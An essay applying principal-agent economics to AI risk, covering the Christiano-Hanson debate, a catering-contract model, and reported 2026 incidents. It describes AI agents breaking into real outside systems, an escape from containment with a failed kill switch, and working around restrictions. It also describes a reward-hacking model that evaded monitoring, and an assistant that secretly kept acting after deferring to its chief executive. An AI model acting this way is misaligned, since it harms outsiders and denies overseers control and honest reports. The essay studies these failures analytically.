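# The probability that at least one powerful AI becomes dangerous through a principal-agent failure

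## Two questions about delegating to capable AI

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act on its behalf, and the agent has aims of its own that it can pursue without the principal noticing. Economists have studied the problem since the 1970s, mostly in firms, and lawyers and political scientists have applied it to contracts and governments. AI researchers later adopted the terms. A company that hands its purchasing to an AI system is in much the same position as an employer, because the system plans and acts, and the company sees only some of what it does. If the system pursues something the company did not intend, and the company cannot see or prevent this in time, the resulting harm is a principal-agent failure.

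People who study AI disagree about how bad principal-agent failures could become once AI agents are very capable. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the question of whether AI agents are harmful on average with the question of how likely it is that at least one of them does grave damage. The chance of one disaster can be high even if the average agent does little harm.

### The owner and the manager

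Suppose a woman pays a manager to run her restaurant in a town where she no longer lives. She is the principal and he is the agent. Every day he chooses among several courses of action, and her income depends on his choices. The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *The Economics of Agency*, called this relationship a pervasive fact of economic life and found something like it in almost all transactions.

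The owner cannot see whether the manager checks the deliveries or goes home at three. She can't learn much from the takings, because his idleness or roadworks outside could each cause a bad month. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard. Hidden information is what he knows and she does not, such as how good he was at the job when she hired him or which supplier would sell the same fish for less.

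None of this would do her much harm if he wanted exactly what she wants. The problem also requires a conflict of interest, which CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a unit of an economics textbook, defines as a situation where one party can gain more only if another does less well. Here, he gets a free afternoon by leaving her delivery unchecked. She can't forbid this in his contract, because a contract can only govern what both sides can observe and a court can verify. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) named the resulting losses agency costs and connected them with the separation of ownership from control.

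*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) applies this problem to AI. In theory, the owner could align her manager perfectly with a complete contingent contract, one that fixes his reward for every action in every possible state of the world. In practice, she cannot foresee every circumstance, and drafting terms for the ones she does foresee takes time and money. The designer of an AI system faces the same gaps in writing a reward function, the rule that assigns a value to each action in each situation and so specifies what the system should aim for. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call an AI misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. This definition covers both a biased hiring tool and a system that resists shutdown. For questions about delegation, a narrower definition is enough: an agent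 is misaligned if its goals or dispositions conflict with what its principals intend. Misalignment in this sense can do great harm or very little. A manager who likes long lunches is misaligned with the owner, but she may still be willing to employ him for decades.

If the restaurant's owner ties the manager's bonus to monthly takings, the manager will push up the takings and may let the ovens decay, because nobody measures their condition. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this lesson directly to AI, warning that a single-minded push on a measurable task may worsen performance on one that can't be measured.

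### The exchange of 2019

On 17 March 2019, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano posted an essay called *What failure looks like* on the forum LessWrong. It describes a world that uses AI widely and loses control of it in two ways, rather than the familiar scenario in which one malicious system surprises its creators and overpowers everyone.

The first half of Christiano's scenario concerns measurable stand-ins for what people want. Trial and error can show how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to check, but it can't show whether he should, because there is no quick way to measure whether she would help create the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes easily checked goals much easier to pursue, and he expected the gap between these and other goals to widen. Police forces would try to reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security,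 and would end up hiding their own failures. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable firms while advisers manipulated them into believing their money was having an effect. For a time people would notice problems and fix the measures, but eventually the fixes would become too complicated for human reasoning, and there might never be a point when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

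The second half concerns systems that seek influence. Training tries many policies, meaning ways of choosing actions, and keeps those that score well. A policy that sought influence for itself would also score well if it understood its situation, because systems that score well are trusted and used. Developers therefore cannot use the score to distinguish it from a policy that does what they want. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. He thought it very plausible that they would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers made a real effort to avoid them.

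Influence-seeking systems would at first be useful, because useful systems are given more to do. Occasionally one would fail badly; Christiano's example is an automated company that runs off with the money. Once society depends so much on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, the systems gain more from such a breakdown than from good behaviour. He expected the breakdown to come in a period of weakness, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

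Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied on his blog that spring in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. He took Christiano to be predicting enormous agency failures, and compared this prediction with what economists know about agency. Their standard measure is the agency rent, which is what an agent gains, beyond the minimum needed to employ it, because the principal cannot fully observe what it knows or does. Hanson wrote that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find only "limited and modest" rents and failures. He asked readers to picture a twelve-year-old king or queen looking for people to manage the kingdom, and doubted that the child would be "on average worse off" with more capable managers.

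Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI risk, answered on 22 May 2019 in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, citing real child rulers. Richard III was supposed to protect the boy king Edward V of England, but deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong was king of Ayutthaya at the age of ten, and his main administrator removed him after 36 days. Armstrong also cited the Guangxu Emperor of China, whom the Empress Dowager Cixi put under house arrest. He argued that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, and that economists mostly study settings where strong institutions stop them from getting away with it.

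A reader commenting on Armstrong's post did not dispute Hanson's summary of the research, but thought it answered a different question from Christiano's. Hanson had asked whether to expect AI agents "on average to be dangerous", and had concluded from human and business agents that the answer was no. The reader thought Christiano's real concern was the likelihood that "at least one powerful AI turns dangerous because of principal agent problems".

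The reader also proposed connecting the two questions by taking the record of how real businesses have failed the people they acted for and imagining the same businesses staffed by ems, Hanson's term for human minds emulated on computers. The reader guessed that this would mostly widen the spread of outcomes, with bigger successes and more damaging failures. If nothing else changed, the risk of catastrophe would rise, but the average outcome need not get worse, because larger successes can offset larger failures.

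The two main parties, Hanson and Christiano, disagreed on what their argument was about. In an interview of 5 September 2019, which the research group AI Impacts published as *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson recalled Christiano denying that he had described an agency problem and saying that his worry was about redistribution of wealth. Hanson said this baffled him because he had thought agency was the whole point of Christiano's post. His reading had some basis, since Christiano had written that the early stages of his scenario would look much like corporate lobbying or principal-agent problems in human institutions.

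### Stating the questions exactly

The reader's two questions don't specify which systems they cover, over what period, or how much harm counts, so neither has a definite answer. The table adds these details. The one-year period is an example, and any fixed period would work.

| | The average question | The at-least-one question |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Are principals worse off, on average, for delegating to capable AI agents? | How probable is it that one or more capable AI agents do grave damage through a principal-agent failure? |
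| Population | Every capable AI agent that principals put to work, whoever built it | The same agents |
| Period | One year | The same year |
| Threshold of harm | Any net loss to the principal, compared with a weaker agent or none | Damage, to anyone, above a high level fixed in advance, such as a thousand deaths |
| Form of the answer | A gain or loss per agent | A probability for the whole population |

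Let *n* be the number of agents, *x*ᵢ what agent *i* gains or loses for its principal over the year, *h*ᵢ the damage it does to anyone through a principal-agent failure, and *H* the level at which damage counts as grave. The average question asks whether the expected value of (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ)/*n* is below zero. The at-least-one question asks for the probability that the largest of *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ reaches *H*. Because the first question concerns a mean and the second a maximum, agents can be expected to benefit their principals on average even when at least one of them is likely to do grave damage.

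In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 agents, 999 each earn their principals $100,000 over a year, and one destroys $50 million by emptying a pension fund it was supposed to manage. The principals gain $99.9 million and lose $50 million, so delegation leaves them $49.9 million ahead, an average of $49,900 per agent. But if grave damage in this example means a loss of more than $10 million, at least one agent has caused it. Anyone who knew beforehand that the fleet contained such an agent, and that it would act within the year, would have put the probability of at least one agent causing grave damage at 1.

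Delegation can also lose money on average even when no agent is dangerous. This happens if each of the 1,000 agents costs its principal $1,000 more than it brings in, but none causes close to $10 million of damage.

A large enough disaster does show up in the average. If the one bad agent had destroyed $200 million, the fleet would have lost an average of $100,100 per agent, and the answers to both questions would have been bad. The average hides a disaster when people count good agents instead of adding up gains and losses, since 999 out of 1,000 is an excellent record. It also hides one when the loss falls on people outside the delegation, whose losses aren't in any principal's accounts, or when the figures predate the bad agent's actions.

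The probability also depends a good deal on the threshold and period chosen. With a threshold of $100, at least one failure in any large fleet is almost certain, and is no cause for alarm. A longer period or a larger fleet can never lower the chance that at least one agent crosses a given threshold, but the failure rate per agent may stay level or fall as the fleet grows.

Hanson's imaginary child ruler and Armstrong's historical ones do not contradict each other once the two questions are separated. Young monarchs as a group might do better with more capable regents, even though those regents depose or kill a few of them.

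Whether the reader got Christiano right is less clear. Christiano opened by saying that failure would probably not look like a single powerful system taking its creators by surprise. In the half of his scenario about measurable stand-ins, millions of optimisers each pursue a simple goal, and no particular one has to turn dangerous. The phrase "at least one powerful AI" best fits the incidents he expected along the way, such as the company that runs off with the money. In his worst case, a local shock causes a few automated systems to fail, which makes the shock larger and causes more systems to fail. He also left open the possibility that training would nearly always produce influence-seeking systems, in which case the average agent would be dangerous too.

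## Which failures count, and what makes them dangerous

The definition of the event must specify a population of agents, a period and a level of damage, and must also require that the damage come from a principal-agent failure. AI agents can contribute to disasters without failing their principals. An agent may do exactly what a criminal tells it to, make an honest mistake while trying to help, or cause harm that its principal knows about and is willing to let other people bear. Including these disasters would define a broader event with a higher probability.

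### Misuse, error and accepted harm

Misuse is the easiest to separate from principal-agent failure, because a human wanted the harm. If a fraudster tells an agent to empty a company's accounts and it does so, the agent has done what its principal wanted. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places loss of control among the malfunctions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, drew a similar line when it assessed whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. It considered only threats that stem largely from a model's own actions, and left out those in which deliberate human harm plays a central role (Anthropic, 2025).

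The word "central" leaves room for mixed cases. Suppose the fraudster's agent also knocks out a hospital's network on its way to the accounts. The theft is still misuse. The damage to the hospital is a principal-agent failure if the fraudster would have stopped the agent had he been watching, but it is harm he accepts if he would not have cared. It therefore makes more sense to classify each harm separately than the incident as a whole.

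Economists would call accepted harm an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the bargain. If a landlord's pricing agent raises rents until tenants move out, and the landlord is happy with that, the tenants' complaint is against the landlord. It can be hard to find out what a principal would have accepted. Anthropic reported that in a business simulation its model Claude Fable 5 found reasons to engage in price-fixing, which it had earlier described as unethical. If the principal had been a real shopkeeper, her customers would have lost the same money whether or not she approved, but the case would count as a principal-agent failure only if she would have forbidden the price-fixing. She would also have a motive for not asking about it, so a reasonable rule is to treat a harm as accepted if the principal knew about it or deliberately avoided finding out.

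Accepting a risk is different from accepting the harm. A firm that employs van drivers knows that some of them will crash, but it doesn't intend any of the crashes. Without this distinction, nothing would count as a failure, because everyone who delegates knows that delegation can go wrong.

Honest error is harder to separate, because from outside it can look identical to a failure of loyalty. An agent that misreads an instruction, or acts on a false belief, also gives its principal something she did not intend. One test is to correct the belief and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic ran this test on incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer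 to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning, but it changed its mind in September 2026.

Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from points inside the recorded runs and altered the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which is roughly what one would expect if the attack was a careless error. By contrast, clearer signs that the systems were real made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise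 that it came from a real system.

Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, which seems right for Mythos 5. A false belief excuses an agent if it explains the act, but Mythos 5 seems to have formed its belief because of its goal of finishing the task.

A fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, is closer to the innocent end. SecurityWeek reported that the model repeatedly tried to abandon its task after finding that it couldn't reach the target, and consistently said afterwards that it had believed its actions were part of the test. It also never questioned whether it had permission. The model's account deserves little weight, since Anthropic has admitted that in July it relied too heavily on such statements.

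### Whose intentions count

The restaurant owner was her manager's only principal. A commercial AI agent usually has several, because one company develops the model, another builds it into a product and a user gives it tasks. These parties can want different things. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment relative to a particular party, then takes the developer's point of view. An Anthropic research post on "agentic misalignment" takes the user's, and describes a model that follows its own motivation against the user's instructions.

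Neither the user's intentions nor the developer's are enough on their own to define a failure. Judged only by the user's intentions, a model that refuses to write a computer virus has failed, even though its developer trained it to refuse. A shopping assistant with a secret bias towards its developer's products would count as a success if only the developer's intentions mattered, even though it cheats its customers.

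A stricter rule handles both cases. An act counts as a principal-agent failure only when no party with authority over that act intended it. This excludes the refusal, because the developer intended it. It also excludes the crooked shopping assistant, which becomes a case of misuse by the developer. The rule picks out the events at issue in the argument about dangerous AI, where a system does something that nobody asked for, though a cheated customer might reasonably object that her agent still betrayed her. A user has authority over what an agent does with her own mailbox, but she can't give it permission to enter someone else's.

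This rule applies to a test of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, deliberately gave it internet access, and ran it without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had accepted a risk by giving the model internet access, but neither it nor Anthropic intended the model to act against real outsiders, so those nine runs count.

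Sometimes one principal's own instructions conflict. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a research scenario in which Claude played Atlas, an internal assistant at Anthropic, with instructions to be helpful and honest and to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Atlas found conflicting results in a safety evaluation of a forthcoming model and emailed the fictional chief executive, who replied that he had reviewed the evidence and would proceed. Atlas told him it respected that the decision was his, but kept working behind the scenes.

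Human organisations normally give a specific decision by the person entitled to make it priority over a general instruction, with exceptions for whistleblowers. One could defend Atlas by pointing to the general instruction, but the normal practice seems the better guide here because Atlas had just acknowledged whose decision it was. A real case in which the agent's disobedience turns out well is harder to classify. It would still be a principal-agent failure in the sense that the agent acted against the principal, but it would have caused no harm.

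### A scale of severity

Even with these boundaries, "failure" covers everything from a wrongly submitted web form to the end of human control over AI. The table separates four steps.

| Step | What it consists of | What evidence would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended act | An agent does something that none of its principals intended | A record of the act and of what the principals wanted |
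| Lasting unintended goal | An agent pursues an aim that none of its principals intended, across different tasks or over a long time | The same aim in unrelated settings, including ones where it gets in the way of the task |
| Lasting goal with the means to do large damage | A system with such an aim also has the skill, access and permissions to cause grave harm | Evidence of the aim, plus evidence of what the system can do where it is deployed |
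| Loss of control | AI systems act outside anyone's control, and control is impossible or extremely costly to regain | Serious attempts to stop or correct the systems that fail, or that succeed only at extreme cost |

An agent does not have to go through these steps in order. An agent that manages a power grid could kill people through one reckless act, without having any lasting goal. The influence-seeking systems in Christiano's scenario behave well for as long as that serves their aims, so a lasting goal could exist for years before it led to a single recorded unintended act. A careless agent does harm at more or less random moments, and people can often fix the fault after the first one. A lasting goal adds to the danger because an agent that has one can keep trying, and may wait until nobody is able to stop it.

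Other scales are based on outcomes alone. Uuk and colleagues describe a 2025 scheme by Stix and colleagues that rates an event by its severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the consequences). An event low on both is a "deviation", one with high severity but low persistence is "bounded" loss of control, and one high on both is "strict" loss of control. An advantage of this scheme is that nobody has to find out what a model was aiming at. But the aim matters for forecasting, because it affects how likely the next event is.

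The third step also requires a threshold for "large damage", and published thresholds differ widely. OpenAI's is more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage from a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a trillion dollars in his estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI.

### The incidents of 2026

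On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported the police department's account that the site's records showed the tip marked as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to the police. The department did not know about it until Anthropic got in touch in October, more than eleven weeks later.

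Anthropic wanted practice tasks and did not intend to send false evidence to a murder inquiry. The harm was small, though the tip could have caused distress and wasted effort if it had gone through. This is an unintended act, and a borderline one even at that level, because a model that has to make up tasks for a web page with a form will naturally fill in the form. Nothing about the episode suggests a lasting goal. The police learned what had happened only because Anthropic told them, and people harmed by a worse act might also depend on the developer to tell them.

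Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier. It called most of these cases "persistence", meaning that when the model could not complete a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

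The tasks had nothing to do with hacking. A Korean-language summary on the developers' forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), lists web searches, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection. It also relays Anthropic's view that clearer statements of what was off limits might have prevented some of the failures. This is only a partial excuse, because incomplete instructions are an old problem in contracts between humans, and a competent employee does not need a written rule against picking a lock that stands between him and his task. Each failure is still an unintended act, but together they point to a disposition that shows up across different kinds of work, which brings them closer to the second step.

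On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from a training environment that OpenAI had intended to keep restricted. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reported that the mechanism for stopping the model did not work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described new arrangements under which frontier training runs without live internet access and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

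The known consequence of this incident was the pause. The incident belongs on the first step, as an unintended act, because a model can find a way past a barrier while pursuing only its assigned task. But unlike the incidents in Anthropic's October report, it involved a failure of the stopping mechanism, which is one of the things that would have to go wrong before humans lost control. OpenAI was still able to halt the work, and resumed it eleven days later.

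The earlier break-ins did more damage. In July, during cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody told the agents to target Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the intrusion lasted five days and that the models were apparently looking for the test answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) concluded that isolated computing environments alone cannot contain highly capable models.

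In Anthropic's worst case, Mythos 5 published malicious software, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a real security company's database. Opus 4.7 copied user data in bulk from a company it had mistaken for its target, and deleted records. A third model stopped when it identified the systems as real, but this may have been luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. On this evidence, the break-ins were serious unintended acts but did not involve a lasting unintended goal of the kind Christiano feared.

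Training has produced something like a lasting goal in an experiment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company deliberately trained a large model in 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. The model came to pursue high scores strongly and to accept harm along the way. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward function, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The researchers set out to produce this goal, so the experiment was not itself a failure, but it shows that flawed training can create such a goal. Flawed training environments are common enough that in April 2026 Anthropic flagged more than 10% of those it was using.

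A milder example arose by accident in February, while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, a habit it had apparently carried over from tasks that did. Anthropic went back to an earlier version, discarding three days of training. No harm followed, because the principal noticed the unintended disposition in time.

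At the lowest step, the probability that at least one capable agent committed an unintended act in 2026 is 1, since several did, and for 2027 it must be very close to 1. This probability doesn't measure how often the average agent fails. Anthropic's broad search for incidents covered about 481 million transcripts and found only the four break-ins at that level of severity. These involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. In the British test, the corresponding figure was more than one in five. Anthropic's figure includes enormous amounts of work in which a break-in was hardly possible, while the British figure comes from a test of hacking with the safeguards off. The two are too different to combine into an average rate, but either one shows that at least one failure occurred.

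The probability is also 1 for a lasting unintended goal if a persistent drive to finish the task counts as a goal, because Anthropic's models have already shown one. If the goal has to be separate from the task, none of these incidents is an example. An estimate of the chance of "misaligned AI" could therefore be almost anywhere between zero and one, depending on which step it refers to, and readers can't dispute it until that step is specified.

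### What "loss of control" means

The most severe category, loss of control, also has a definition problem. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term for systems that come to operate outside human control. Uuk and colleagues explain that an earlier edition distinguished passive from active cases. In passive cases, people hand over important decisions because they trust AI systems or because competitors are doing the same, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In active cases, the systems themselves act to get around or oppose human oversight. Christiano's story about measurable stand-ins is largely passive, and his influence-seeking systems are active.

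*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most writers on the subject fail to define control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so a person can lose control even when no AI system has gained it. It illustrates the general idea with a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so stays hungry. Control in this sense comes in degrees and is always relative to someone. It requires the ability to set and revise goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with disturbances; and enough agreement between the goals of the parts and those of the whole.

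This account is good at locating what went wrong. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed the one by the early version of Opus 4.6, which was a failure of sensing. OpenAI's stopping mechanism did not work, which was a failure of intervention, and the company lost control of one training job but not of its research programme. Anthropic also found that one type of monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The agent's bias would have impaired its principal's sensing, because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation convinced the monitor too.

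The same breadth makes the definition unsuitable for the top of the scale. Chin and colleagues hold that people can lose varying degrees of control to AI far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible. By that definition, the chance of at least one loss of control is probably close to 1, but that figure is little help in estimating the chance of catastrophe. Uuk and colleagues also use a fairly broad definition, under which control is lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Anthropic has conceded that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the break-ins, so it had already failed to predict a system's behavior reliably.

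The narrower definition in the table is more useful for forecasting catastrophe because it requires that control be impossible or extremely costly to regain. No incident described here came close to meeting it. Its drawback is that it excludes cases where one government or company keeps command of a powerful AI system and uses it to dominate everyone else. Chin and colleagues would say that the rest of humanity had lost control, but under the narrower definition this is misuse, because someone still controls the system, so a forecast of principal-agent failures leaves it out.

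## What the economics of agency says about smarter agents

Hanson's reply to Christiano drew on economists' models of agency, in which the principal loses only a modest amount by delegating, even though the agent reasons perfectly. A model simple enough to work through by hand shows why the losses stay modest and what would have to change for them to become large.

### Paying for effort that nobody sees

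Suppose the restaurant owner hires an agent to win a catering contract. Winning brings her 100 and losing brings her nothing. The agent wins with probability 0.8 if it works hard and 0.4 if it idles. Hard work costs the agent 10, and idling costs it nothing. The owner finds out whether she has won, but not how hard the agent worked. She can't fine it for losing, because wages can't be negative. Both care only about their expected gains, and the agent has no better offer elsewhere.

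If the owner could watch the agent, she would pay it 10 for hard work and nothing for idling. Her expected gain would be 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70.

Since she can't watch the agent, she has to make hard work the better choice for it. Paying it when she loses would only reward idleness, so she offers a wage *w* for winning and nothing otherwise. The agent expects 0.8*w* − 10 from working hard and 0.4*w* from idling. It works hard if 0.8*w* − 10 is at least 0.4*w*, so *w* must be at least 25.

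She offers 25. Her expected wage bill is 0.8 × 25 = 20, so she expects to keep 60, compared with 40 if she paid nothing and let the agent idle. The agent expects to receive 20 for work that costs it 10, so its agency rent is 10.

Rival agents can bid this rent away only if they have something to forfeit. If a rival with nothing to forfeit asked for 20 on winning, it would gain 6 by working and 8 by idling, so the owner would be right to refuse the bid. An agent that receives 15 for winning and pays 10 for losing has just enough reason to work, and its average earnings exactly cover the cost of its work. The rent therefore comes from hidden effort combined with the rule that wages can't fall below zero.

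The size of the rent depends on how much the result reveals about the agent's effort. If *p* is the chance of success with effort, *q* the chance without it and *c* the cost of effort, the rent is *qc*/(*p* − *q*). Lowering *q* from 0.4 to 0.2 cuts the rent from 10 to about 3. Raising *q* to 0.6 would increase the rent to 30, but the owner would not pay it, because the owner does better with an idle agent that succeeds 60% of the time without pay.

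In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson distinguishes rents from agency failure, where the principal gets less of what she wants whether or not the agent earns anything extra. In the catering model, if the contract is worth only 40, hard work would still add 16 to the owner's expected income and cost the agent 10, for a net gain of 6. But the owner would have to pay the agent 20 to work hard, so she pays nothing and the agent idles. The agent earns no rent, but the possible gain of 6 is lost.

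### An action missing from the contract

So far the agent has had two choices, and the owner has known about both. She may be disappointed, but she can't lose money, because she pays only when she wins. The agent might also have a third choice that has never occurred to her. It could ignore the catering contract and sell her customers' card details, which would gain it 30 and cost her 1,000.

The agent would gain 30 by selling the details and 10 by working, so it sells them. The owner, who expected to gain 60, loses 1,000. Nothing in her contract limits the damage, because the agent considers only its own gain and would have made the same choice if the sale had cost her a million.

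If she had known about the danger, she could have raised the wage to 50, which would have made honest work also worth 30 to the agent (0.8 × 50 − 10 = 30).

| Situation | Wage | Agent's expected gain | Owner's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner sees the effort | 10 for hard work, win or lose | 0 | 70 |
| Effort is hidden | 25 for winning | 10 | 60 |
| Agent can also sell the card details, and the owner doesn't know | 25 for winning | 30 | −1,000 |
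| Agent can also sell the card details, and the owner knows | 50 for winning | 30 | 40 |

She could therefore have spent 20 to prevent a loss of 1,000. The higher wage would have been worth paying if she thought there was more than about a 1.9% chance that the agent could make such a sale. But to set that wage, she has to know roughly what the sale is worth to the agent, and she can't estimate that if she hasn't thought of the sale.

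The rent is a poor measure of the damage here. The agent gains only 20 more than it would have by working, while the owner ends up 1,060 below what she expected.

A more capable agent can help or hurt the owner. It might do the same work at a cost of 5, which would lower the wage to 12.5 and the rent to 5, and leave her with 70. But it is also more likely to notice the card details. The perfectly rational agents of economic theory never notice anything new in this way, because perfect rationality means choosing the best option from a list the economist has written.

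### Hanson's argument

Hanson treats the perfectly rational agents of economic models as infinitely intelligent, yet their rents are modest. He infers that greater intelligence alone should not turn a tolerable agency problem into a disaster. He expects rents and failures to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the activity. In the catering model, for example, doubling every amount raises the agent's rent to 20 and the owner's gain to 120.

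He then puts the burden of proof, or at least of argument, on anyone who says AI differs radically from the cases economists have studied. When he wrote, Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent".

Hanson thinks agency can be difficult. He lists conditions that make it harder, including noisier information about results, impatience, aversion to risk, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can coordinate with one another, but he does not list intelligence. Some of the conditions he does list matter for AI. Copies of one model are easy to replace and compare, which should help the principal, but they may also coordinate more easily.

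His essay ended by arguing that even severe problems would not justify trying to solve them long before the details are known. This argument was stronger in 2019 than it is now, because companies can study the failures of agents they already use.

### Perfectly rational principals

Economists normally assume that principals, and not only agents, are perfectly rational, as Christiano pointed out in his reply. He argued that if the principal is less capable than her agent, the gap should work like extra hidden information, because there are things she could in principle have deduced but didn't. Hanson answered that only particular kinds of information cause agency problems, such as information about the agent's ability and effort, and that he saw no obvious reason for smarter agents to have much more of that kind of information.

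Both points still hold after a small change to the catering model. The numbers stay the same, but the task is now to prepare a set of accounts, whose quality is harder to judge than whether a contract was won. If the owner mistakes half of the bad accounts for good ones, she pays a hard-working agent with probability 0.9 and an idle one with probability 0.7. The difference between these probabilities is half what it was, so the wage that makes work worthwhile doubles to 50. She would pay 45 on average and keep 35. She does better by paying nothing and accepting idle work, which leaves her with 40.

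Her poor judgement has reduced what she collects from 60 to 40, so a gap in ability does make delegation less useful, as Christiano expected. But however bad a judge she becomes, she can still pay nothing and collect 40, provided the agent has no choices that she doesn't know about.

Few economists have modelled a principal who is less capable than her agent. Hanson said that such models exist and don't show huge added rents. When a reader asked which ones, he linked to Google Scholar searches and three papers. According to the reader, the agent's rationality was limited in all three, and the principal was either perfectly rational or equally limited. Researchers who searched again in 2020, and consulted several contract theorists, found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Economists have had little reason to write more, since they worry more often about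 a shrewd firm taking advantage of an individual than the reverse. Hanson is right that rational agents earn modest rents, but hardly any of the work behind that claim concerns the case he and Christiano were arguing about.

Another criticism is that results about agency are brittle, meaning that a small change in assumptions can change them a great deal. In the catering model, the rent tripled when the idle agent's chance of success rose from 0.4 to 0.6. Rents will vary from task to task, so nobody can infer the general size of "AI rents" from existing work.

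In a comment under his essay, Hanson dismissed such criticism as "generic excuses", because no literature can explore every combination of assumptions. He added that people make the same objection to every kind of economic theory, and could make it to any theory in any field. He is right that brittleness alone proves little. In the simple catering model, the owner never ends up below zero, whatever the probabilities. Adding an action she does not know about changes the answer far more than adjusting the probabilities does.

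### Disasters that nobody foresaw

In the great majority of agency models, the principal knows everything the agent could do. This assumption rules out unforeseen catastrophes, so the modest losses in these models are not evidence that such catastrophes are unlikely.

A few economists have dropped the assumption. In one of their models, an employer doesn't realise that a worker can improve this year's results in ways that harm the firm later. The worker does so, and the employer suffers. Some economists consider such models uninformative because their conclusions follow almost immediately from their assumptions.

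The view that such models can't help is "arbitrary and wrong", Hanson wrote in a comment collected in *All of RobinHanson's Comments + Replies*, a page of his writing on a forum for AI alignment research. He argued that if principals in ordinary life are often unaware of what their agents can do, then models of unawareness would be a useful addition to economics, and the critics should build some. If principals aren't often unaware, he said, the critics have to explain why AI would create unawareness of a different type or scale. He also pointed out that economists find supply and demand useful even though it is a simple model whose conclusions follow directly from its assumptions.

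The answer to the second half of the dilemma is that a large gap in intelligence would itself be a new source of unawareness. A principal can usually imagine most of what a human employee might do, because she could do much of it herself. The first half is harder to dismiss. In the catering model, the loss of 1,000 is an assumption, but the price of preventing it and the 1.9% threshold are not obvious in advance, and an owner could act on them.

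Models of this kind can't be used to estimate the probability that a harmful action exists and that the principal has missed it. The chance that at least one powerful AI becomes dangerous depends heavily on that probability, which has to be estimated from other evidence. The break-ins of 2026 took Anthropic by surprise, so even a careful developer can be in the restaurant owner's position.

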